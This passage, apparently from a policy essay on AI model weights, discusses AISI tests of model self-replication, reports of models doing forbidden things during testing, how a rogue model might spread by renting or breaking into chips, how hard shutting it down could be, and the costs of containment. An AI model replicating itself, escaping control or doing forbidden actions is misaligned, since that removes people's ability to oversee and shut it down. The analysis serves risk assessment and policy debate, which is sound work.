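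The tests took place in controlled, simplified environments, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In earlier tests, the models had been weaker at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would keep running. No model had tried to replicate without being told to. These results are a year old, and by late 2026 four large companies had reported models doing unplanned or forbidden things during testing. Those reports make the lack of unprompted replication attempts less reassuring, though such behavior is different from replication.

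Self-replicating software also needs a suitable environment, as Brown and Duguid said of all replicators. The "I Love You" virus could run on almost any office computer, but a terabyte of weights needs expensive chips that somebody already owns and pays to power. The number of copies might double quickly at first, then stop growing when the model ran out of chips it could rent or break into. This protection weakens as smaller models become more capable. If a dangerous model established itself, shutting it down could be extremely difficult. Barnett cites a study of last resorts, such as shutting down the global internet, and thinks even these might fail.

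### What containment would cost

Containing weights makes users depend on a few companies. According to AISI, open models let users keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it without fear that the developer will change or withdraw it. Researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety work. Open models can be much cheaper too. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 to run on a leading closed model and an estimated $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable. The low price helps small companies test their defences, but it also helps attackers.

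The risk of concentrated power is a more serious objection. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up in charge of the first superhuman AI that a company controls. This is a fair argument against leaving the companies alone, but it doesn't show that the treaty's own authorities would be safe. The same risk counts against relying on secrecy instead of a treaty, because keeping weights secret while training continues increases the advantage of whoever holds them.

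The danger is similar between countries. Hatz notes that controls run by a club of advanced states risk deepening the divide between them and everyone else, a complaint that many countries already make about nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what might happen if rival governments came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that American AI would soon threaten their survival. Some might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

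The United States could promise not to use its advantage in that way, but Patell and Guest explain why the promise would be hard to believe. A penalty that would deter a government today may look trivial once AI has made that government much richer and stronger, and a later president may have different aims. They think reassurance could still work if rivals are unsure whether such a decisive advantage is possible, as they probably are now. Reassuring rivals would get harder as evidence grew that it is possible.
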